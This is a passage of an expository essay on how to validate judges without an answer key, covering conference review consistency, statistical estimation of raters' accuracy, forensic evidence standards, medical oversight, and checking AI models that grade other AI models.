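If every paper had one right decision, the ceiling argument would apply here too. One committee would have been wrong about each of the 203 papers the committees disagreed on, so at least 203 of the 1,764 decisions, or 11.5%, would have been wrong. But many papers may not have had one right decision. When the organisers asked the senior reviewers about the papers they had disagreed on, the reviewers said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. If we ignore the disagreements that a committee had marked as close calls, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

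The disagreement was more serious for 24 papers, where each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The editor can then tell which committee did better by checking the proof or reading the earlier paper. However, reviewers stood by their own committee in 45% of the answers and said the other had been right in only 7%.

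The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One recommended 29 for a talk or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Prize juries are likely to have the same problem, since they choose among the few entries that are hardest to separate.

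One flaw in the experiment was that authors knew they had two sets of reviewers, and some put more work into answering the reviewers who seemed more favourable. For 50 papers, they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. This could have made the committees look less consistent than they otherwise would have, but only two of those papers were accepted.

Nobody has tested how often two committees at ICLR would disagree about the same papers, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated it from 134,912 public reviews. He separated the differences between papers from the differences between reviewers of the same paper, then simulated pairs of committees. They disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. The real figure may be higher, because when Huang applied the method to NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9%, whereas the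 real committees in that year's experiment disagreed on 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

### Why a more consistent committee may not be better

Cortes and Lawrence found that, after adjusting for each reviewer's generosity, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share. A conference can reduce the effect of these opinions by assigning more reviewers to each paper, though each extra reviewer helps less than the last.

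This makes the decisions more consistent, but Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong. For example, two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree almost perfectly. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI models can be significantly more consistent than the NeurIPS committees were, but a program that counted references would be even more consistent.

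Cortes and Lawrence add that if a committee is going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary. An original paper that half the reviewers in a field dislike will probably be accepted somewhere after two or three attempts, but if every reviewer has learned to dislike that sort of paper, it may never be accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with citations seven years later to see whether the scores measured anything besides opinion. Among the accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones, much as Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

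Citations are a poor substitute for an answer key, because a correct paper that is useful to only a few people may get few citations. The accepted papers also had similar scores, which makes any correlation between scores and citations harder to find. Even so, the comparison gave the organisers a check that did not rely on more reviewers' scores, as a third committee would have.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

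Suppose two referees agree on 74% of the papers they both read. The editor can't tell from this how accurate either is, because one may be 90% accurate and the other 80%, or one may be perfect and the other 74%. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes this point about medical observers and argues for using three.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They had patient records in mind. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied the same model to anaesthetists who rate how healthy patients are.

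The model assumes that each patient belongs to a true category, which nobody can see. Each doctor has a table of error rates. It gives, for example, the chance that he puts a patient in category 3 when she belongs in category 2. The procedure then goes round a loop:

1. Guess every patient's category, for instance by taking a majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each doctor's error rates.
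3. Use those rates to give the better doctors more weight, and guess the categories again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

In the full version, the guesses are probabilities. If a 90% accurate doctor says a patient is ill and two 60% accurate doctors say she is well, the first doctor's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the other two have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If patients are equally likely to be ill or well, the odds are 4 to 1 that the outvoted doctor is right.

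Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) point out in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that it is guaranteed only to reach a local maximum, an answer that no small change would improve. A very different answer might fit the data better, so careful users run the procedure from several starting guesses.

The doctors' own verdicts supply the answer key used to grade them, which looks like Roxanne checking her fuel gauge against itself. But the doctors can contradict one another. If they make their mistakes independently, bad doctors will often disagree with each other as well as with good ones.

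### Working out the case of three judges

The simplest case needs only school algebra. Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently, and are each as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Call the first judge's accuracy p₁ and the second's p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

It helps to replace accuracy with c = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for someone tossing a coin, and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Then p = (1 + c)/2, and the formula becomes

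agreement = (1 + c₁c₂)/2, or 2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂.

The same holds for the other two pairs. Suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. Then:

- c₁c₂ = 0.48
- c₁c₃ = 0.32
- c₂c₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So c₁ is 0.8, which makes c₂ 0.6 and c₃ 0.4. The editor has worked out, without knowing any of the answers, that the judges are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate.

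However, c₁ could also be −0.8, which has the same square. Then c₂ is −0.6, c₃ is −0.4, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Three judges who are usually wrong agree exactly as often as three who are usually right, so more cases would not show which answer is correct. To choose, the editor has to assume that the judges beat chance.

Everyone who uses the method makes some assumption about how accurate the judges are. Jaffe and colleagues assume that more than half of the judges are better than random. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak presumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time. On Nguyen's account of a cognitive island, an outsider has no independent way to establish even these modest assumptions.

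Elsewhere, a single known answer may be enough to tell good judges from bad ones. Suppose the editor knows the answer to one typical question and all three judges get it right. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%, if they are the good judges, and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, if they are the bad ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 84. The question should not be unusually easy, because judges who are wrong about everything difficult might still get it right.

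The assumption that judges are equally accurate on both answers also matters. Suppose three referees each reject 90% of papers at random without reading them. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, because both usually say no. The formula then gives each a c of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. Jaffe and colleagues avoid this error by measuring how much two judges' verdicts vary together beyond what their overall rates of yes and no would produce, which is zero for these referees.

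The editor also needs plenty of cases. With only 50 papers, an agreement rate that is really 62% could easily come out at 55%. If the other two rates stayed the same, the first judge's accuracy would then come out at 112%. She would know that figure was wrong, but a slightly smaller error would give a wrong figure that looked plausible. Jaffe and colleagues show that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so she needs four times as many cases to halve it.

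### Judges who copy one another

The method depends most on the judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose two referees are each 60% accurate but always give the same verdict, because one copies the other. A third works alone and is 90% accurate. The first two agree with each other on every paper, but each agrees with the third on only 58%, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

The three products are now 1, 0.16 and 0.16. For either copier, c² = 1 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 1, so each comes out as 100% accurate. For the third referee, c² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 1, so c is 0.16 and his accuracy comes out at 58%, and the editor would dismiss him even though he is the only good referee she had.

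Partial copying distorts the estimates nearly as much. If the second referee copies the first on half of the papers and works independently on the rest, the two will agree 76% of the time. The formula then gives an accuracy of about 86% for each of them and about 61% for the good referee.

Referees can also share errors without copying. Two who learned a mistaken rule from the same textbook will apply it to the same papers, as will AI models that learned from similar data. The doctors in Vienna all arrived with dirty hands without consulting one another. *Ranking and combining multiple predictions without labeled data* (2013) suggests looking for near-independence among "advisers who did not communicate with each other" and among methods built on different principles or sources. Keeping referees apart prevents copying, but substantially reducing errors from shared training requires choosing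 referees who were trained differently.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes one sign in the figures that referees' errors are not independent. On a finite set of papers, a referee's true accuracy must be a fraction, such as 43 out of 50. If the formula leaves a square root that doesn't reduce to a fraction, the referees' errors on those papers can't have been exactly independent. This test would miss the copying pair, because the square roots in their case come out as 1 and 0.16, which can both be written as fractions.

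A fourth judge gives a better test. Call the copiers A and B and the good referee C, and add D, who works alone and is 80% accurate. If all four were independent, we could split them into two pairs in any of the three possible ways, multiply the pairs' values of 2 × agreement − 1, and get the same number each time. Here the results are:

- A with B, and C with D: 1 × 0.48 = 0.48
- A with C, and B with D: 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.0192
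- A with D, and B with C: 0.12 × 0.16 = 0.0192

The first number is 25 times the others, so some of the referees' errors aren't independent. But the agreement rates fit two explanations equally well. Either A and B copy each other, or A and B are both perfect while C and D are 58% and 56% accurate and share many of their mistakes. To choose between these explanations, the editor needs a fact about the referees that isn't in their verdicts, such as that A and B share an office.

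### Letting judges rate one another

A group can ask its members to rate one another instead of comparing their verdicts on cases. Ratings from good judges should count for more, so a good judge is someone good judges rate highly. This sounds just like the useless pair of definitions in which good judges are those who approve of good acts, and good acts are those that good judges approve of.

In his 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, Aaronson explains how mathematics can make such a definition usable. The early web-search methods of Jon Kleinberg and of Google's founders relied on a similar idea, that a page is important if important pages link to it. At 16, Aaronson thought of applying this idea to ethics by defining a moral person as one who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones.

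To calculate the scores, we start everyone with the same number of credits. In each round, a person gains credits for cooperating with others, and gains more if those others already have many credits. We repeat this until everyone's share of the total stabilizes.

For judges, we can use the ratings they receive. Suppose three poets give one another from zero to three stars.

| Poet | Stars from Iris | Stars from Joan | Stars from Karl | Total |
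|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Joan | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Karl | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |

Each poet starts with one credit. In every round, a poet's new credits are the sum of the stars she received, each multiplied by the credits of the poet who gave it. After one round, Iris has 6, Joan 4 and Karl 1. In the second round, Iris gets 3 × 4 from Joan and 3 × 1 from Karl, for a total of 15, while Joan gets 9 and Karl 6. The shares eventually settle at 50%, 33% and 17%. Karl has only 9% of the stars, but he gets 17% of the credits because his single star came from Iris.

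Mathematicians call the final scores the principal eigenvector of the table. A list of numbers is an eigenvector if a round of this calculation multiplies them all by the same amount. For example, if the poets' credits are 3, 2 and 1 and the next round makes them 9, 6 and 3, their shares don't change. As long as a chain of ratings leads from every poet to every other, only one set of shares has this property and gives every poet more than zero. So this definition has a definite answer, unlike the pair about good judges and good acts, because the stars don't depend on the definition.

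### Two societies of mutual admirers

A definite answer may still be a bad one. Suppose five poets each give one star to every other member of their group and none to anyone else, and four poets in a rival group do the same. Everyone starts with one credit. Each poet in the larger group receives stars from four people, so her credits quadruple every round, while those of each poet in the smaller group triple.

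After ten rounds, a member of the larger group has about 18 times as many credits as a member of the smaller one, and the larger group holds 96% of the total. After 20 rounds it holds 99.7%. Eventually the four rivals are left with nothing, even if they are the only good poets.

The four could win by giving one another two stars instead of one. Their credits would then grow sixfold in every round, and they would take everything. They could also win by recruiting two more friends. Nguyen's runaway echo chamber has the same weakness, because the people who choose the experts are the ones the experts encourage.

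We could change the rules so that each poet must divide her credits among the people she admires, as web pages do in the search methods Aaronson describes. No credits would then pass between the groups, so the five poets would keep five ninths of the total and the four would keep four ninths. This result looks fairer, but it reflects only how many people were in each group at the start.

Aaronson gives a moral version of the problem, in which 98% of a population are kind to one another and cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2% are kind to one another and cruel in return. The calculation rates the majority as almost perfectly good and the persecuted minority as almost perfectly evil, because the minority are unkind to people who are kind to nearly everyone.

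The results can also depend on the lowest score a judge can give. Aaronson's former student Tyler Singer-Clark tested this with computer programs that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with one another and were scored on how they treated their partners. When the lowest score was 0, the program that always cooperated ranked first. When it was −1, programs gained credit for punishing bad partners, and the program that always cooperated fell below the middle of the table. The program that always refused came last both times.

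The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein makes a similar point in *Plato at the Googleplex*, where a programmer tells Plato that Google's method can settle what justice is. Plato shows him that picking a version of the method already involves moral choices. Aaronson agrees that no such calculation can be the foundation of morality, but replies that Google's ranking is extremely useful even though its engineers also needed a prior idea of what makes a page important.

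The comparison with Google leaves out that its engineers could find out which version of the ranking worked, because someone who searches for a train timetable can see whether the first result is one. A society of poets that ranks its members in the same way could ask readers whether they enjoy the top-ranked members' poems, but not if it also holds that only poets can judge poetry.

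## Organising review when practitioners hold the right to judge

Even if only practitioners can judge the skill in a piece of work, they need not organise the judging. Somebody has to choose the test, decide how to score it, appoint the panel that considers the result, and decide what happens to people who fail. Most of this doesn't take the practitioner's skill. A magistrate can't tell whether two smudged fingerprints came from the same finger, but she can have someone take 100 smudged prints from known fingers, show them to an examiner, and count his mistakes.

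Forensic science is a good example of what happens when practitioners make these decisions themselves, because American courts let them do so for much of the twentieth century.

### Who belongs to the field

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to let a defendant use the result of an early lie detector, which measured blood pressure. The judges held that the basis of expert testimony must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and this became the usual rule in American courts.

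The rule looks sensible for judges who can't assess a method themselves, but its effect depends on who counts as the field. The Frye judges looked for acceptance among "physiological and psychological authorities", few of whom can have earned a living from lie detectors. If a later court took the field of bite-mark analysis to be the dentists who compare bite marks for the courts, it would be asking people who earned a living from the method whether it worked. Dentists who doubted the method would be less likely to take up the work, so acceptance would tend to be high even if the method was useless.

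A court's choice of which field must accept a theory can decide a case. Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted experts to testify that violent shaking had injured babies. According to Casemine, a legal database, an appeal court excluded the testimony because the State had shown that paediatricians generally accepted the theory, but not that specialists in biomechanics did. If the court had treated paediatrics as the whole field, the testimony would have met the standard of general acceptance.

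In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more factors to consider when assessing scientific evidence. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) lists the factors: whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether it has been peer reviewed, whether standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Practitioners' acceptance still counts, but a judge can also ask for an error rate, which doesn't depend on what practitioners think of their own work.

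### Choosing the test

The reliability of an error rate depends on the test that produced it. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, set out how to test methods that compare a mark from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. When such a method relies on an examiner's judgement, PCAST says the only way to validate it is to give many examiners many comparisons whose right answers the researchers know, and count the errors. PCAST calls this a black-box study because nobody needs to understand how the examiners reach their judgements.

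The samples should be as poor as those in real cases, and the examiners shouldn't know the answers. The researchers should fix the design and the analysis in advance. People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should repeat it.

Practitioners had offered weaker support for their methods. The professional association of firearm and toolmark examiners said its members could attribute two marks to the same tool when the marks were in "sufficient agreement". It defined this as agreement so close that it was a "practical impossibility" for another tool to have made the mark. When PCAST pointed out the circularity, the FBI Laboratory replied that practical impossibility is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

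A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the unit's error rate was one in 11 million, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years, with one known mistake. He assumed that every mistake had come to light. When the FBI Laboratory later tested examiners on prints whose source was known, the error rate was roughly one in several hundred.

PCAST accepted that experience might qualify a surgeon to judge whether another doctor had acted properly in the operating theatre. But how often different people's teeth leave similar marks is a question of fact, and bite-mark examiners can't learn the answer from casework because they rarely find out when they were wrong.

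Practitioners can also make a test so easy that passing it means little. The president of the leading American company that tests forensic examiners said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

Examiners should still help to design the test, since they know what prints from a real burglary look like. The FBI Laboratory ran one of the studies that PCAST praised most, with 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. But someone without a stake in the result should have the final say. New York's highest court took a similar view of DNA evidence in 2020, criticising reliance on what Midpage's *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* calls an "insular agency validation".

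### Bite marks and fingerprints since 2016

Bite-mark analysis did badly when researchers tested it. In one study PCAST reviewed, examiners compared bites in pigskin with the teeth of three people. Some bites came from a fourth person, whose teeth the examiners never saw. Examiners certified by the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the specialists' own professional body, wrongly matched about one in six of those bites to one of the three people.

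The board had also shown 100 photographs of injuries to certified examiners. All 38 who finished the study agreed in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. Examiners deserve some credit for this result, since their own board produced it.

Another study had a flawed answer key. It used four bite marks, three of them from criminal cases, and treated the defendants convicted in those cases as the true biters. If mistaken bite-mark testimony had helped convict one of them, an examiner who repeated the mistake would have been marked correct.

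PCAST concluded that the method was far from valid and advised against spending much on trying to rescue it. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, objected to the report's logic in a letter to President Obama. As the National Academies describe the dispute, the association suggested that methods based on experience rather than science don't need validation studies. PCAST replied that it wasn't clear how else anyone could test them. Having a second examiner check the first doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly measures whether examiners agree.

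*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2023) is a further review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Forensic Resources, it found a lack of support for the method's three main premises: that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records their unique features accurately, and that examiners can interpret the marks.

Courts have been slow to overturn convictions that relied on discredited forensic methods. In July 2026 Robert Lyons left an Oregon jail 37 years after police arrested him for murder. KLCC's *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (2026) reports that his was the first conviction overturned under a 2025 state law on such methods, although he still faced the original charges. In September a federal judge called bite-mark analysis "rank speculation" and overturned the conviction of Charles McCrory, whom Alabama had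 imprisoned in 1985 for killing his wife. Segura and Smith (2026), in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder*, report that the state asked the judge to reconsider and that McCrory was still in prison in late October.

Neither ruling establishes that the man was innocent, but both removed evidence that the jury should probably never have heard. McCrory's trial lawyer remembers bringing his own dentist to court in 1985. The dentist listened to the state's expert and said there was no way the expert could say that. He could see the problem without being a bite-mark examiner, though this is the defence lawyer's account, given four decades later.

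Fingerprint evidence is much stronger. PCAST judged the method valid in principle, but with a false-positive rate higher than many jurors would expect, which could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. In a New Jersey burglary case where prints were the only evidence linking the defendant to the crimes, the trial judge admitted them without a hearing, partly because the state's courts had accepted such evidence for a century. The State of New Jersey (2026) argued on appeal that the method's strong track record made a costly hearing unnecessary. In *State v. French G. Lee*, Rabner (2026) disagreed, writing for a unanimous state Supreme Court that ordered a hearing without taking a view on the outcome.

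### Deciding how to score it

Even a good test can produce very different error rates, depending on how someone counts the answers. Suppose examiners see 1,000 pairs of prints, and the two prints in each pair come from different people. They call 10 pairs matches, 650 non-matches and 340 inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
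| Leave them out | 10 / 660 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |

An examiner who wanted to look good would choose the first row, because he could get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. PCAST recommends the second row for juries, because evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite answer. In its extreme example, a method produces 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false matches and no correct results. Reporting a 1% error rate for this method would mislead a jury, because every definite answer was wrong.

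The first row is also useful, because a juror needs to know how often examiners recognise a true match to work out how strong the evidence from a reported match is. If examiners report a match for 800 of 1,000 matching pairs, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is 80% divided by 1%, or 80. If they report a match for only 20, the ratio is 2, although the false-match rate is still 1%. So a laboratory should publish all the counts, for matching and non-matching pairs, rather than one percentage.

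The third row counts "inconclusive" as an error, just like wrongly matching an innocent person's prints. This could be fair if all the prints were clear, since each pair would then have an answer that a good examiner should find. If 340 pairs were too smudged for anyone to compare, "inconclusive" was the right answer for those pairs. But if other examiners decide which pairs were too smudged, a failing they all share will look like good judgement.

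A laboratory can avoid some of this by mixing test samples into ordinary casework, so that examiners don't know which samples are tests. If examiners answer "inconclusive" for 34% of pairs in an announced test but only 10% in comparable casework, the test makes them look more accurate than they are in casework. PCAST wanted large laboratories to adopt blind testing widely within five years, and one in Houston had already started.

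The size of the test matters too. Someone who makes no mistakes in ten comparisons could easily have a true error rate of 20%. By PCAST's calculation, a jury should hear that the error rate could be as high as 26% after ten correct answers out of ten, and as high as 3% after 100 out of 100.

The people who will use the results should therefore choose the scoring rule, with a statistician's help. They can do it without being able to compare fingerprints. They should ask practitioners which samples are impossible to judge, and settle the rule before anyone sees the results.

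### A test that astrologers helped to design

Practitioners who fail an outside test often say that it didn't measure their skill. The physicist Shawn Carlson's test of astrology, published in *Nature* in 1985, made this reply harder to make. Astrologers nominated by an American astrological organisation helped to plan the test, agreed that it was fair, and chose most of the 28 astrologers who took part.

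Each astrologer received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles based on a standard questionnaire, and had to pick out the profile that belonged to that person. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, and the astrologers had predicted they would be right at least half the time. Neither they nor the people who dealt with them during the test knew the answers.

They chose correctly in 40 of 116 cases, or 34%. If their true success rate had been 50%, the chance of a score that low would have been less than one in 1,000.

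Critics later objected that the questionnaire measured personality poorly. The objection has some support, because volunteers in another part of the study had failed to recognise their own profiles. But the astrologers had accepted the questionnaire and predicted that they would succeed with it.

The psychologist Suitbert Ertel reanalysed the figures in 2009. The astrologers had also named a second choice, and the right profile was among their top two in 86 cases, against about 77 expected by chance. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good about once in 20 tries. His result might justify a new test with that scoring rule fixed beforehand, but it doesn't reverse the original one, since anyone who tries several ways of scoring a failed test has a fair chance of finding one that looks better.

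Agreeing on the terms gave the astrologers a fair hearing without letting them judge their own work. The same arrangement would work for any group that claims a skill outsiders don't understand, as long as it is willing to predict something outsiders can check.

### Appointing the panel

Someone then has to decide whether the results are bad enough to investigate. In the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, the people under suspicion largely made that decision themselves. A public inquiry chaired by the lawyer Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit.

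An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had collected figures on the deaths and raised his concerns with colleagues. But one of the two surgeons, James Wisheart, was also the hospital's medical director for part of this time, so a colleague worried about his work might have had to complain to Wisheart himself. The chief executive, who was also a doctor, thought clinical matters were for clinicians. In January 1995 the unit's doctors met to discuss whether an operation on a small boy, Joshua Loveday, should go ahead the next day. They agreed that it should, and Joshua died.

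The inquiry found plenty of data at Bristol, but nobody had a clear duty to act on it, because the hospital, the health department and the surgeons' professional body each tended to think the job belonged to someone else.

A better panel would still have included heart surgeons, because someone had to judge whether the deaths came from poor technique, late diagnosis or very sick patients. It could have used surgeons from other hospitals who had not trained or worked with the Bristol surgeons. The inquiry used outside clinicians to review patients' records, and statisticians to compare Bristol's death rates with those elsewhere. The statisticians guard against a fault that all the surgeons share, such as the dirty hands in Vienna.

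An outsider should choose the review panel's members and chair its meetings. If the panel is reviewing a surgeon's work, for example, the outsider doesn't need to understand the surgery to refuse a seat to the surgeon's former business partner, or to insist that the panel look at every death rather than a selection.

### Deciding the penalty

How far a surgeon fell below the normal standard is largely a medical question. But other surgeons have no special authority to decide whether patients should have to run the extra risk while she improves, since that is not mainly a medical question. They may also be lenient because they can imagine making the same mistake, or harsh because the scandal embarrasses them.

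Britain has gradually given laypeople more say in such decisions. In 1858 Parliament created the General Medical Council, which can stop a doctor from practising. The council had no lay member until 1926, and doctors kept their majority for the rest of the century. After Bristol, and the conviction of the family doctor Harold Shipman for murdering his patients, the government reformed it. Since 2009 half its members have been laypeople, and doctors no longer elect the medical members. Cases now go to a separate tribunal service, and every tribunal includes at least one doctor and one layperson.

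Lay members may defer to the doctors they sit with, so equal numbers don't guarantee equal influence. Doctors also aren't always lenient with one another. The old council, which had a medical majority, struck off Wisheart and the Bristol chief executive in 1998 and restricted the other surgeon's work. But it acted three years after the last disputed operation. The main advantage of lay members may be that, without professional loyalties, they can insist on hearing a case sooner.

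A penalty can be partial. In court, the judge decides whether to exclude evidence from a weak method, admit it, or admit it with limits, as the National Academies note. Some judges have let firearms examiners testify that a gun could have fired a cartridge, but not that it did. Such limits suit a method that is better than guessing but less certain than its practitioners believe.

### What outside measurement can spoil

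Outsiders tend to reward what they can measure, which is a good argument for letting practitioners keep more control. The government once required English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that some services then recorded a suspicious number of arrivals just inside the limit. A paramedic could have warned that recorded response times were easy to manipulate, and that a patient's survival matters more than whether the ambulance arrives within eight minutes.

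Measurement can also change whom practitioners are willing to help. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals had responded by operating on healthier patients, and that sicker patients had done worse as a result. Eric Peterson and colleagues had earlier studied older patients in New York and found falling death rates and no sign that they were losing access to surgery. The two studies used different patients and comparisons, so the harm isn't certain, but a regulator should look for it before publishing similar figures.

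Forensic laboratories run the same risk. If a laboratory punishes false matches and ignores everything else, its examiners will sensibly call every difficult pair inconclusive. The laboratory's error rate will fall, but detectives will lose evidence that might have cleared an innocent suspect.

These are reasons to let practitioners challenge a measure before it comes into use and report when colleagues start gaming it, but not to let them veto every measure, since the Bristol surgeons could have used such a veto too. A regulator can publish practitioners' objections with its own reply, then change the measure if the problems practitioners predicted appear.

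Practitioners have to do more of the reviewing when outsiders have nothing worthwhile to measure. A poetry prize has no answer key, and sales figures would reward the wrong books. If the organisers believe only poets can judge poetry, they can let poets read the entries and choose the winner. They can still have someone else remove the names from the entries, draw the jurors by lot from a long list of published poets, and exclude anyone whose student or spouse has entered.

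## Validating an AI system that grades AI systems

Two AI models can be too alike for one to grade the other. This is harder to detect than a poetry prize juror's marriage to one of the poets, because models from different companies may have learned from much the same text.

An automated judge is an AI model that grades the outputs of AI models. It may mark a single answer right or wrong, or pick the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives two reasons to use one: human ratings are slow and expensive, and older programs that counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer worked badly on open-ended questions. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use automated verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply the rewards for training. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect the next model as well as the published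 scores.

### Where self-certification comes in

An AI judge without an answer key will probably pass a model's wrong answer if it would make the same mistake itself. A second model used to check the judge may make that mistake too.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges of code quality on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had labelled the other 39, so for most of the test the reported agreement was with another model. The systems that wrote the code and the judges that graded it also all ran on one family of models. The paper is unusually open about both facts, which it lists among its limitations.

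Adding more models doesn't solve this, because the method of estimating judges' accuracy from their agreement fails when they share errors. Somebody has to compare the verdicts with labels that didn't come from a model. A workable procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from every model the judge will grade. Remove the models' names, and have at least two experts mark each answer without seeing the judge's verdict.
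2. Measure how often the experts agree, and settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand.
3. Run the judge on the same answers. For each model, work out what share of the right answers it passes and what share of the wrong ones.
4. Use those two rates to correct the judge's scores, and report a margin of error.
5. Compare the rates for models in the judge's own family with the rates for other models.
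6. Repeat all this with a fresh sample when the judge, its instructions or the graded models change.

Step 3 needs two rates because overall agreement can mislead. If 90% of the answers are right, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 90% of the time.

### Experts who disagree or change their minds

The experts' labels are imperfect too. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three people marked each of 1,200 answers, mostly to questions about business and finance, with a correct answer in front of them. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers left out another 14% as too ambiguous. That was reasonable for their purposes, but a judge in practical use has to grade ambiguous answers as well, so it may do worse there than in the study. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) adds that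 a judge trained on human labels inherits their biases, so its agreement with the same sort of labeller is weak evidence that either is right.

Experts may also change their standards while they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them decide on those criteria. For example, a doctor marking appointment summaries may not realise until the twentieth that leaving out a drug's dose should count as a failure. Her first 19 marks then follow a different standard from the rest.

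Shankar's tool, EvalGen, uses this. It suggests criteria and ways of testing them, asks the user to grade some outputs, and keeps the tests that best match the user's grades. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but the same grades can't validate it, because the tool chose the tests to match them. The doctor should settle her criteria on a trial batch, write them down, and mark a fresh batch for the validation. Shankar also found that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen. A new model with new faults may therefore need new criteria.

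### Correcting the score

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and grades a model that is right 60% of the time. Out of 100 answers, it passes 54 of the 60 right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 66%.

With this judge, a model that got everything wrong would score 30%, and one that got everything right would score 90%. A score of 66% is 36 points above the bottom of that 60-point range, or 60% of the way up. In general,

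true accuracy = (score − pass rate on wrong answers) / (pass rate on right answers − pass rate on wrong answers).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated judges. Few people seem to use it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes, such as asking the same question in several ways.

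Without a correction, this judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones. It gives a score of 42% to a model that is right 20% of the time and 87% to one that is right 95% of the time. It also understates progress, since an improvement in accuracy from 60% to 70% raises the score only from 66% to 72%.

### Whether the judge favours its relatives

Now suppose the judge passes 40% of wrong answers from models in its own family, because it tends to make the same mistakes. If one of these models is also right 60% of the time, the judge will pass 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones out of every 100, giving the model a score of 70%.

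| Model | True accuracy | Raw score | Corrected with the unrelated model's rates | Corrected with its own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 60% | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| Relative | 60% | 70% | 67% | 60% |

The fourth column shows the error that can result from measuring a judge's pass rates once and reusing them. The two models are equally good, but the correction widens a false gap of 4 points to nearly 7. It widens the gap more when the judge is worse, because it divides by the difference between the judge's two pass rates.

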